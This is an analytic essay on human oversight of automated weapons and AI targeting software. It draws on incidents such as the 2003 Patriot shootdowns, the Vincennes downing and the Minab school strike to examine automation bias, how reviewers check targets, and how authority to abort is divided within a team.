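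The studies suggest that lay samples overstate how often trained people will follow wrong advice on a task they know. Simulations probably understate lapses of attention, because participants in these experiments made one decision after another for a few minutes and never sat through an uneventful watch. Kahn and colleagues say their design couldn't test errors of omission, and missing the coach because no alarm sounded would be one. The participants in these studies also didn't believe that hesitating might get them killed.

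### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its crew sits in a van and works from symbols on a radar display. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think-tank CNAS, classes it as a human-on-the-loop system, and its crew can quickly take back control from the automatic mode.

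In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew saw a symbol for one coming straight at them. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry report, they had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's identification transponder, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

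The inquiry found several causes. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were based on missile types from around the world instead of the threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of who was flying nearby. They had completed their training, but it had focused on recognising generic threats and hadn't taught them to spot false alarms.

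A minute is more than three times the 17 seconds available for saving the coach. The crew perceived the symbol correctly and had time to think about it, but they had almost nothing to help them understand that it was wrong.

A day later, an American F-16 pilot fired at and destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile.

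Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby so that a person would have to act before anything could fire. When the false missile track appeared, headquarters told a battery to bring its launchers to ready. The battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, apparently without anyone intending it to.

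Horowitz and Kahn describe the two fatal accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. They add that an organisational habit of defaulting to automatic settings made the accidents more likely.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that crews had used a largely automatic procedure and had learned to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms, more than the nine real missiles. The board recommended giving operators more control and supporting this with new software, displays and training.

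John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who studied the accidents, put much of the blame on uncritical trust in the automation. In 2017 he still thought the Army's training fell short of what the job required. Training is often slow to improve after accidents because it is easier to change a classification rule than to give every crew months of demanding practice.

### Aegis and the opposite mistake

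The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, also has an automatic mode. Scharre contrasts how Aegis crews use their system with how Patriot crews used theirs in 2003. An Aegis captain and combat team decide in advance which threats the ship may engage automatically and under what conditions, and they adjust those rules to the waters they are in. In other modes a person must act before the ship fires, and the crew can also block firing with a physical key.

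This keeps people usefully involved because the team has to think about what the automation will do before they switch it on. A Patriot crew that had asked which friendly aircraft might match the criteria for an anti-radiation missile would have been better prepared for the Tornado. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because a warship has a larger team and a senior officer on the spot. Neither system has fired often enough in automatic mode for anyone to compare accident rates.

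In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis ship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the result under extreme stress. The Navy's own inquiry supports a narrower claim, that Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. CNAS attributes the shootdown to cognitive overload, as the commanders were also dealing with gunboats.

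The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a false classification, while the *Vincennes* crew that shot down Flight 655 overlooked accurate data. Telling operators to trust the machine less might have prevented the first error, but it would not have prevented the second. Both crews needed a quick way to check the one fact on which the attack depended.

### Shorter watches and more to do

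Breaks have the oldest supporting evidence. Mackworth found that men who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept performing at about the level of their first half-hour. For the munitions, this schedule requires two people for each operator's seat. Every handover adds a risk, because the incoming operator can see the current situation but doesn't yet know how it developed. The two operators should overlap for a few minutes and never change places during a dive.

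Onnasch's results imply that the supervisor should have an active part in the task. One way is to have the operator identify each target before seeing the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest interventions of this kind, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. They cite Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who used them to reduce over-reliance on AI advice when people planned healthy meals. Buçinca's 199 participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a military that lets operators choose their own interface may well lose the benefit.

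Answering first isn't enough to keep operators from deferring to the machine. Holbrook's participants all committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still gave way when the two differed. A first answer is useful because it puts the disagreement on record, so the crew can attach a rule to it. If the operator identifies a vehicle as a lorry and the seeker classifies it as a radar truck, the munition should pause until a second source settles the matter, whatever the operator says after seeing the seeker's answer.

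### Inserted errors

Airports deal with the rarity of real threats by adding false ones. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns immediately whether they caught it. Screeners therefore see threats more often, which should reduce misses according to Wolfe's results, and airports can measure each screener's performance.

A ground station could do the same by adding an image of a coach to the video from a munition. The inserted image should always be a reason to stop, never a false target, so that a mistake causes a delay rather than a death. It should appear only while the munition is searching, because an operator dealing with a fake coach during a dive might miss a real one. The screen must reveal the test as soon as the operator responds. Otherwise operators will start to assume that anything strange is a test, which would be worse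 than having no tests.

A weakness of the method is that operators learn to find the particular kinds of error that the software inserts, and more frequent tests won't fix this. If every inserted error involves a coach, operators may get very good at spotting those errors but no better at noticing that an enemy has put transmitters on old lorries.

### Uncertainty and practice with failures

A display that shows when a system's confidence is low gives the operator a reason to check those outputs more closely. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested a confidence display in 2006 with 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator, using an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Such a display can still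 mislead the operator if a weapon's seeker assigns high confidence to a decoy.

West Point cadets seem to consider how well an aid has been tested when deciding whether to follow its advice. Kahn and colleagues told participants that an aid had either completed extensive testing or was still undergoing it. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases after advice from a well-tested aid and in 4.6% after advice from one still being tested. Matched civilians changed their answers at nearly the same rate for both, 11.7% and 11.4%.

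Training can also expose people to failures before they meet them in combat. Elin Bahner and colleagues tried this in 2008 with 24 people running a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, although the training didn't eliminate over-reliance on it. The study was small, but its result fits the Tornado inquiry's criticism of training that left out false alarms. Crews should practise with failures that look convincing, since the Patriot's false missile appeared as an ordinary symbol.

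### Do explanations help?

The explanations that many designers want machines to give can make a system look competent whether or not it is right. For example, a seeker that reports "signal matches library entry 14" will give the same reason for a radar and for a decoy. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti for the finding that explanations can make misplaced trust more likely when they are simplistic or demand a lot of mental effort, especially among people who know little about AI.

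In the Israeli experiments, explanatory features reduced aversion to the software and led to more thoughtful evaluation of its recommendations, according to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*. Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information removed the gap between human and machine intelligence. This is an improvement if people had been rejecting sound recommendations merely because they came from a machine.

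Whether explanations make strikes safer depends on which additional recommendations they lead people to accept. Suppose a crew approves 80% of right targets and 40% of wrong ones without explanations, and 90% and 50% with them. With explanations, the crew trusts the system more but also approves more wrong targets. An experiment could test this by including wrong recommendations and comparing how often people reject them with and without explanations.

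Until somebody does that for a given system, the safest explanations are ones the operator can check. The display could put the received signal beside the library entry, show the camera image, and state when each was recorded. An operator can examine this evidence and disagree with the system's conclusion, which is hard to do with a sentence explaining the system's confidence.

### How many errors the crew will stop

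A crew stops an error only if the error is visible, somebody notices it, and somebody acts on it in time. Suppose that 90% of a weapon's errors produce some visible sign, that the operator notices 70% of those, and that the crew acts in time on 80% of the errors noticed. The share stopped is

0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.504

or about half. Each figure sounds respectable, and together they let one error through for each one they catch. The next table shows the effect of halving the failures at each step.

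| Change | Visible | Noticed | Acted on in time | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| An independent sensor reveals half of the hidden errors | 95% | 70% | 80% | 53% |
| Breaks and inserted tests halve the errors that go unnoticed | 90% | 85% | 80% | 61% |
| Authority to abort alone halves the late responses | 90% | 70% | 90% | 57% |
| All three | 95% | 85% | 90% | 73% |

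Noticing errors is the weakest step here, so improving it helps most. Fatigue can weaken it further. If the share of errors the operator notices falls from 70% to 60% later in the watch, the crew stops only 43% of all errors.

Testers have to measure the percentages in exercises that follow the same errors through all three steps. Errors that are hard to see also tend to be noticed late, so measuring reaction time on obvious errors will overstate performance on the last step. Small trials also leave a lot of uncertainty. If an operator notices 14 of 20 inserted errors, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. With the other two figures unchanged, the crew might be stopping anywhere from a third to nearly two-thirds of all errors.

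If a mission produces four unrelated errors, the crew has about a 6% chance of stopping all of them at the starting figures, and about a 28% chance with all three improvements. A commander who expects that many errors and can't accept a single wrong strike near the town shouldn't treat the operator's vigilance as sufficient reason to launch.

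## Checking targets proposed by software

With decision-support software, a person approves every attack, often well before anyone launches a weapon, so the reviewer usually has far more than the 17 seconds available for saving the coach. But the reviewer sees only a record of the target, and the software has already influenced which records appear and in what order. Even a careful reviewer can therefore approve a wrong target because everything on the screen supports it.

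### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Amnesty International reports that strikes across the country began at 9.45 that morning, and that the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later (*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school*, 2026). Just Security, a legal journal, says between 170 and 264 pupils were present.

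The death toll is uncertain. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* gives 168 deaths, but also a later count of 156 by the town's prosecutor, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Iranian officials have also put the toll at 175, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Most of these numbers come from Iranian authorities. The US government had confirmed none of them by mid-March, though UN experts initially found Iran's figures credible.

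The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that had once been part of the base. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites Amnesty's finding that a wall between the school and the base appeared on satellite pictures between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that the school had been online for years, with dozens of photographs of the children. The attack that hit the school also hit at least six buildings inside the base.

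The fullest account of how the school became a target is a Bloomberg investigation, which also ran as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. They described a series of small failures:

1. Years earlier, analysts had classified the whole site as a military compound, and nobody corrected the entry in the main intelligence database.
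2. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system with no connection to that database.
3. In late February 2026 the administration demanded an overwhelming first day of strikes, which left staff less time to settle the targets.
4. Staff loaded the site into Maven with its old classification, and it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day.
5. Nobody from the command's civilian-harm team, which the Pentagon had cut from ten people to one, reviewed it.

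Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review such a target. According to The New Indian Express, which summarises the Bloomberg report, confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout.

### What Maven did

The outdated record is the best-supported part of this account. Reuters (2026) reported it within two weeks of the strike. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), relaying the New York Times, says US Central Command set the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Anyone can check the changes to the site on commercial satellite pictures. The evidence for the analyst's note in the unconnected system comes from Bloomberg's sources, and the Pentagon has declined to comment except to say it is still investigating.

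Maven's role is disputed. The officials say some Central Command staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

These accounts are compatible, because staff can trust a program to make a check that its maker never promised. The check then doesn't happen, and nobody notices. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

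None of the reporting shows that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. Air Force Times reports that Maven includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but that doesn't establish whether anyone used Claude on this target.

People working without AI have made a similar mistake. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because CIA officers had worked out the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. The embassy had moved to the site three years earlier, but the databases reviewers used to check the target still listed the embassy at its old address.

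Maven may still have made the error at Minab less likely to be caught. Staff used to spend hours preparing a target list, and the officials say that much of this work took several minutes with Maven. During those hours, someone might have opened a recent picture of the site, though nobody can show that they would have.

### The unpublished inquiry

In March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would investigate the strike on the school, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, told Congress in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end". Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version of the report in April and the command has held on to it since, Egypt Independent reports.

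The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg story, said in October that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold the report until after the elections. Defence bills in both houses of Congress contain clauses meant to force its release. On 22 November the Russian news site 72news.ru still said, in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), that the cause of the strike had not been officially stated.

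The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame and said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, though the mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

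Iran says it has started legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries. Iranian state television reported the claim, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated it in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026).

Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies.

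### Six checks before approval

A reviewer should first find the original observation behind the record, including who saw what and when. Intelligence databases copy from one another, so five entries describing a site as a barracks may all come from one analyst's note, in which case they count as one piece of evidence. The reviewer should also search every available system by location. A search of only the main database would have missed the 2019 note about Minab.

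The record's age comes next, counted from the last observation of the site, which may be years before the last edit to the file. Suppose 2% of the sites on a target list change their use each year. The share of records that are wrong after t years is then

1 − 0.98^t

which is about 1% after six months and 18% after ten years. On a list of 1,000 targets, that is the difference between 10 wrong records and about 183. The 2% is invented, but a headquarters could estimate its own rate by rechecking a random sample of old records.

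The reviewer needs a source that would not be wrong for the same reason as the data behind the proposed target. At Minab, the school's website was one such source. A conflict between sources should stop the target from going forward until somebody has explained it. The conflict alone shouldn't rule the target out, because an enemy could invent a school website to protect a base.

To find out what has changed on the ground, the reviewer compares a current picture with the one that justified the original classification. A comparison with last year's picture can miss older changes. The wall at Minab was up by 2017, and a 2018 picture shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, so software comparing pictures from 2025 and 2026 might have found nothing new.

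If the record wrongly classifies a building as a barracks, the estimate of civilian harm can easily be wrong too, because the building appears to have no civilians in it. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that a building is a barracks, and the only alternative is a school with 200 people inside. The expected number of civilians at risk is 0.05 × 200 = 10, not zero. This average can help reviewers decide which targets to check again, but it can't justify an attack, and the law presumes that a school is civilian when there is doubt. Civilian-harm teams start from the people in the area instead of the target file, and they help compile no-strike lists that include schools, according to WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*.

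Last, somebody looks at the target again just before release, and during the weapon's flight if it can still be diverted, because the duty to suspend an attack continues after launch. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked whether those responsible for the Minab strike should have known that the school would be full before midday. A picture of children in the yard would have been enough to stop the attack. But if the children were indoors, the building might have looked much like an office on the base, so a last look can't replace the earlier checks.

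### Reviewers who share a false record

As with sensors, adding a second reviewer helps little if both share a weakness. If two reviewers each miss 30% of wrong targets and work independently, both will miss the same wrong target 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of the time. But if they rely on the same false record, they may both miss the error every time.

A real list will contain both errors that reviewers miss independently of one another and errors from false records, which nobody relying on the database can detect. Suppose 40 of 100 wrong targets come from false records, and each reviewer misses 30% of the other 60.

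| Who reviews the targets | Wrong targets missed |
|---|---|
| One reviewer using the database | 58 |
| Two reviewers using the database | 45 |
| Three reviewers using the database | 42 |
| Two using the database, one using only a new picture | 14 |

The last row assumes that the reviewer with the new picture misses 30% of both kinds of error. Adding more people to review the database will never get the figure below 40. At Minab, several kinds of specialist apparently accepted the classification, so another reviewer using the same database would probably not have saved the school.

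The reviewer who has the new picture should write down what it shows before reading the database's classification, just as an operator should answer before seeing the machine's answer.

### Thirty minutes for each target

Checking 1,000 targets at 30 minutes each takes 500 hours of review. To finish in 24 hours, a headquarters needs 21 review teams working at all times, or 42 teams on 12-hour shifts. If each team reviews targets for no more than 70% of its shift, the headquarters needs 30 teams on duty at a time and 60 in all. With only five teams on duty, even if they review without breaks, each target gets about seven minutes.

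Central Command had more than a day. The New Indian Express says that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days after negotiations collapsed. Over three days, the same 500 hours would need seven teams working at all times, which seems manageable for a command able to strike 1,000 targets a day. Attacks on fixed buildings can also be delayed, and staff can check the buildings months ahead, as long as they check again shortly before the attack.

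Headquarters can save time by spending most of it on the riskiest targets. If staff spend an hour and a half on each of 200 targets near civilians and 15 minutes on each of the other 800, the total is still 500 hours. They first need to sort the targets using a separate map of schools, hospitals and homes. If they had sorted by the database's own classifications, the school would probably have been given only a 15-minute check as part of a military base.

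### Lavender and the Gospel

The most serious allegations of hurried review concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The officers said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said that, in a sample check, the system had been right about 90% of the time.

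The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army's AI-based targeting system produced 100 targets a day during fighting in 2021, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before. The 20-second figure concerns Lavender, not the Gospel.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It has said that the Gospel makes recommendations to an analyst, and that the goal is for the machine's recommendation to completely match the identification a person makes.

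If the officers' figures are right, reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each. With 90% accuracy, about 3,700 of those people would be wrongly marked. Confirming that a target is male would catch the women among them but none of the men. A 20-second check would therefore give almost no protection against the most important error, marking a man who isn't a fighter.

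The officers are anonymous and the army disputes their account, so outsiders can't settle the matter without the review records. The army's denial doesn't rule out the officers' account, because an army can require independent examination while its analysts, under pressure, spend 20 seconds on each name. An expert interviewed by Responsible Statecraft wanted policymakers to press Israel on how the human review process actually works. Aiming for a complete match between the software and the analysts is reasonable if it means improving the software until it agrees with careful analysts, but it is also a worry because analysts who disagree may be seen as slowing things down.

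### Ranked lists and software agents

The five levels of control that Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted come from the roboticist Sharkey. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, he accepts level 2, where a program suggests targets and a person chooses, only if that person has the time and attention to deliberate on each one. He considers a ranked list particularly risky because people tend to accept whatever is at the top. He rejects level 3, where the program selects a target and a person approves it, partly because of an experiment by Mary Cummings on supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators at this level became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong.

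A large quota can turn level 2 into level 3. Suppose software lists 1,050 targets and the staff have orders to strike 1,000. They can reject fewer than one in 20, so in practice they approve nearly every target, even though their formal role is to choose.

Sharkey's rejection of level 3 is probably too sweeping for fixed targets. A reviewer who has an hour, a new image and the freedom to refuse may do better with a single proposed target than someone choosing from a list in one minute. When software does provide a list, commanders need the targets ranked by military value, but reviewers would do better with the same targets ranked by how doubtful they are, starting with those that have the oldest records or are closest to civilians.

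Newer tools do more than rank. A software agent breaks a request into steps, queries databases and runs other programs without a person directing each step. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such project and continuing concerns about how much power these agents have and who governs them.

Suppose a commander asks such a tool how to stop fast boats leaving a harbour. It suggests striking the fuel depot, the pier or the headquarters, and proposes a weapon for each. The commander will probably ask which option would work best. But all three may come from the same outdated database, and comparing them won't reveal that. Asking the tool to double-check won't help if it queries the same database again. The display should therefore show which sources the tool used, how old they were and which relevant ones it could not reach.

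Staff can still take time to check targets that software proposes in seconds. Suppose they used to spend four hours preparing a target and 30 minutes checking it, and software cuts the preparation to three minutes. The whole process falls from 270 minutes to 33, so it is about eight times faster even with the full check. Skipping the check would save another 30 minutes but remove the protection against a false record.

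### What an approval button proves

In September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, that human approval may not amount to control. Military Times quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

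The hearing opened with a case from Kirkuk in 2004. Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic on one man's face and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. On paper they would have looked like a lawful target. An officer who has only a file and an approval button has no comparable chance to notice that something is wrong.

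Approving a target shows that a reviewer accepted the recommendation, but not that they could have found an error. The rate at which reviewers reject targets is a better indication. Suppose 1% of proposed targets are wrong and a team detects 70% of those. It should then correctly reject about 0.7% of the list, or between three and four targets in 500. The chance that it would find nothing to reject in 500 is 0.993^500, or about 3%. A team that approves 500 in a row may have had an unusually good list, but its commander should check whether it did. Reviewers could reject targets at random, so the commander could also add false records to the queue, as airports add images of weapons to baggage X-rays, and count how many the team catches. Staff must remove all the false records before the list goes any further.

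US law currently requires little checking of targets proposed by software. Sean Lyngaas of CNN reports that it makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI to prepare those decisions. A House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would begin to close the gap between the rules for weapons and those for software that helps choose targets. But applying the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to target lists would not settle how many minutes a review needs or which sources it should draw on.

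### The case for the software

Targeting software brings scattered information together. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, saying that people used to move detections by hand among eight or nine systems. The argument for combining information is strong after Minab, where a correct 2019 note stayed for years in a system that targeting staff didn't see. But whether the inputs include the evidence against a target matters more than how many there are. Maven already combined more than 150 data inputs, and the 2019 note was apparently not among them.

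Software could also reduce errors. At the September hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. Software is well suited to this work because it can compare pictures of 1,000 sites without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. Palantir's new function is a promising example, although the evidence for it so far is one unnamed person's account.

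Software can lower the error rate and still increase the number of wrong strikes. If staff strike 100 targets a day and 2% are wrong, they hit two wrong targets a day. If software halves the error rate but allows 1,000 strikes a day, they hit ten a day. If the force has only 1,000 targets in total, the software cuts the total number of wrong strikes from 20 to 10 and may shorten the war. But if faster targeting leads commanders to attack more places, the harm can grow even as accuracy improves. Michael Kurilla, a former head of US Central Command, says that data analytics and later AI allowed the US military to increase its strikes dramatically, so greater harm is a real possibility.

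Speed is most valuable against targets that move or are about to fire. A missile launcher may drive away in ten minutes, and the people it would have hit also deserve protection. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be much use in a war with a country like China, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. He may be right that reviewers could not give every mobile launcher half an hour. The argument for a quick review is much weaker for a building that has stood for a decade. There may be a military reason to hit it in the first hour of a war, but reviewers could still check it the week before.

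Feldstein asked how far the Pentagon is verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Without that information, nobody can say whether Maven has reduced errors overall, and neither its advocates nor its critics should treat one terrible case as an error rate. A trial of the software could start before the next war. Staff could give two groups of reviewers the same 200 old target records, including 40 that were out of date, after confirming the true status of each. Both groups would have the same amount of time, but only one would have the software. The software helps if the group using it approves fewer of the 40 outdated records than the other group does, without rejecting many more of the remaining 160.

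## Dividing authority among operators, teammates and commanders

Noticing an error helps only if the person who notices it has the authority to stop the attack or can quickly reach someone who does. When asking for consent to abort would use up the time available for aborting, the commander has to give that consent before launch. A crew in the middle of an attack has no time to settle other permissions either, so the staff should write down beforehand who is authorized to do what.

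### Writing the allocation

Dividing authority is easier when the staff start with a list of acts rather than a list of people. For each act, they write down who decides, who must be consulted, who may veto the decision, and who takes over if the decision-maker is out of contact.

Any act that makes an attack more likely should have exactly one person deciding it, because two people who can approve a dive may each assume the other has checked the road. Anyone with a veto needs to see the information that would justify using it. If nobody with authority can be reached, the munitions should do whatever is least dangerous, which here means circling and then flying to the empty ground.

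The team for the eight munitions near the town consists of the commander, a deputy, three operators (one of whom leads), the crew member flying the observation drone, the electronic-warfare team, the analyst and the legal adviser.

| Act | Who decides | Who must be consulted | Who may veto | If the person who decides is out of contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate | Commander | Analyst, legal adviser, lead operator | Lead operator, if a check before launch fails | Deputy; otherwise no launch |
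| Set limits | Commander | Legal adviser, electronic-warfare team, lead operator | Higher headquarters | Deputy may tighten the limits but not loosen them |
| Change targets | Commander | Analyst, legal adviser | Lead operator, if the seeker can't reliably recognise the new target | Nobody adds a target; any operator may remove one |
| Approve a dive | Operator assigned to that munition | Drone crew member | Commander, lead operator, drone crew member | Lead operator, after seeing the same pictures; until then the munition circles |
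| Pause | Anyone in the team | Nobody | Nobody | Anyone else in the team |
| Abort a dive | Anyone in the team | Nobody | Nobody | Anyone else in the team |
| Resume | Commander | Whoever called the stop, legal adviser | Higher headquarters | Deputy, if fully briefed; otherwise the munitions stay paused until they have to fly to the empty ground |

The last column covers lost contact between people. If a munition loses its own link, it pauses by itself under the monitoring plan.

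A right to abort is much less useful without a button. Suppose the drone's crew member, like an operator, takes 14 seconds from the start of a dive to see the coach, understand the situation and decide to abort. Telling the operator and waiting for a response takes another three seconds, and the command takes one more to reach the munition. It arrives after 18 seconds, one second too late. With a separate abort button, the crew member's command would arrive after 15 seconds.

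### USS *Vincennes*, July 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The ship shot it down seven minutes later. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), used the ship's data tapes to compare what its Aegis system had recorded with what the crew told the captain, Will Rogers.

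Aegis tracked the airliner climbing steadily to 13,500 feet and received only a civilian transponder code from it. But the sailor responsible for identification, using a separate control panel, briefly picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had left the panel's search window near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and another crew member labeled the track that way on the large display.

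Shortly before the captain fired, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. A Navy medical team suggested that stress had led him to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack he expected, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment". The captain's main adviser on air defence could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he passed on the petty officer's reports without doing so. He later explained that he trusted the people who had made them.

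The way Rogers had divided the work made this more likely. He had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him as adviser, and a less experienced officer, who hadn't finished qualifying, took over coordinating the ship's air defence. The petty officer thought the new coordinator was weak and in effect took the lead himself. The adviser was also handling radio reports to headquarters on both the air and surface battles. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, concluded that the rearrangement had removed a double check on the information reaching the captain.

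One officer challenged the identification, jumping up and saying "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Nobody else disputed the F-14 label. On the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, two sailors judged that the aircraft was a civilian flight. They recalled telling the officer directing the ship's weapons, but that officer didn't remember hearing it.

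Rogers also asked his superiors for permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. They agreed, provided he warned it first, but they had no live data to check his report against, so this extra step added no independent evidence. At 20 miles Rogers held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft, and he fired when it was about 10 miles away.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the adviser's last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was, because so much else pointed to an attack and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. Fogarty found that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data.

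Crowe argued that a captain in battle can't recheck every report and has to rely on his team. This is reasonable, but that reliance makes it more important for someone to check the few facts that could change the decision. Crowe himself wanted the adviser or the air-defence coordinator to confirm important reports, such as one that an aircraft was losing altitude.

Nobody was punished. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary or administrative action. Crist still sent the adviser a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to make sure his information was accurate, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it and the defence secretary agreed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays.

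Fogarty also called for research into stress. The Office of Naval Research sponsored a programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which Johnston and Paris trace to the *Vincennes* and to the earlier attack on the USS *Stark*. They report that experiments showed benefits from practising under stress, training team leaders, and training in critical thinking. In the critical-thinking training, Marvin Cohen and colleagues taught officers to imagine that their assessment was wrong and then explain how the evidence could still look as it did. On the *Vincennes*, that exercise might have prompted somebody to ask where else the F-14 code could have come from.

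### USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg*, another Aegis ship, fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew of two ejected. The second missed the other jet by one or two aircraft lengths. The ship also targeted a third jet without firing, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

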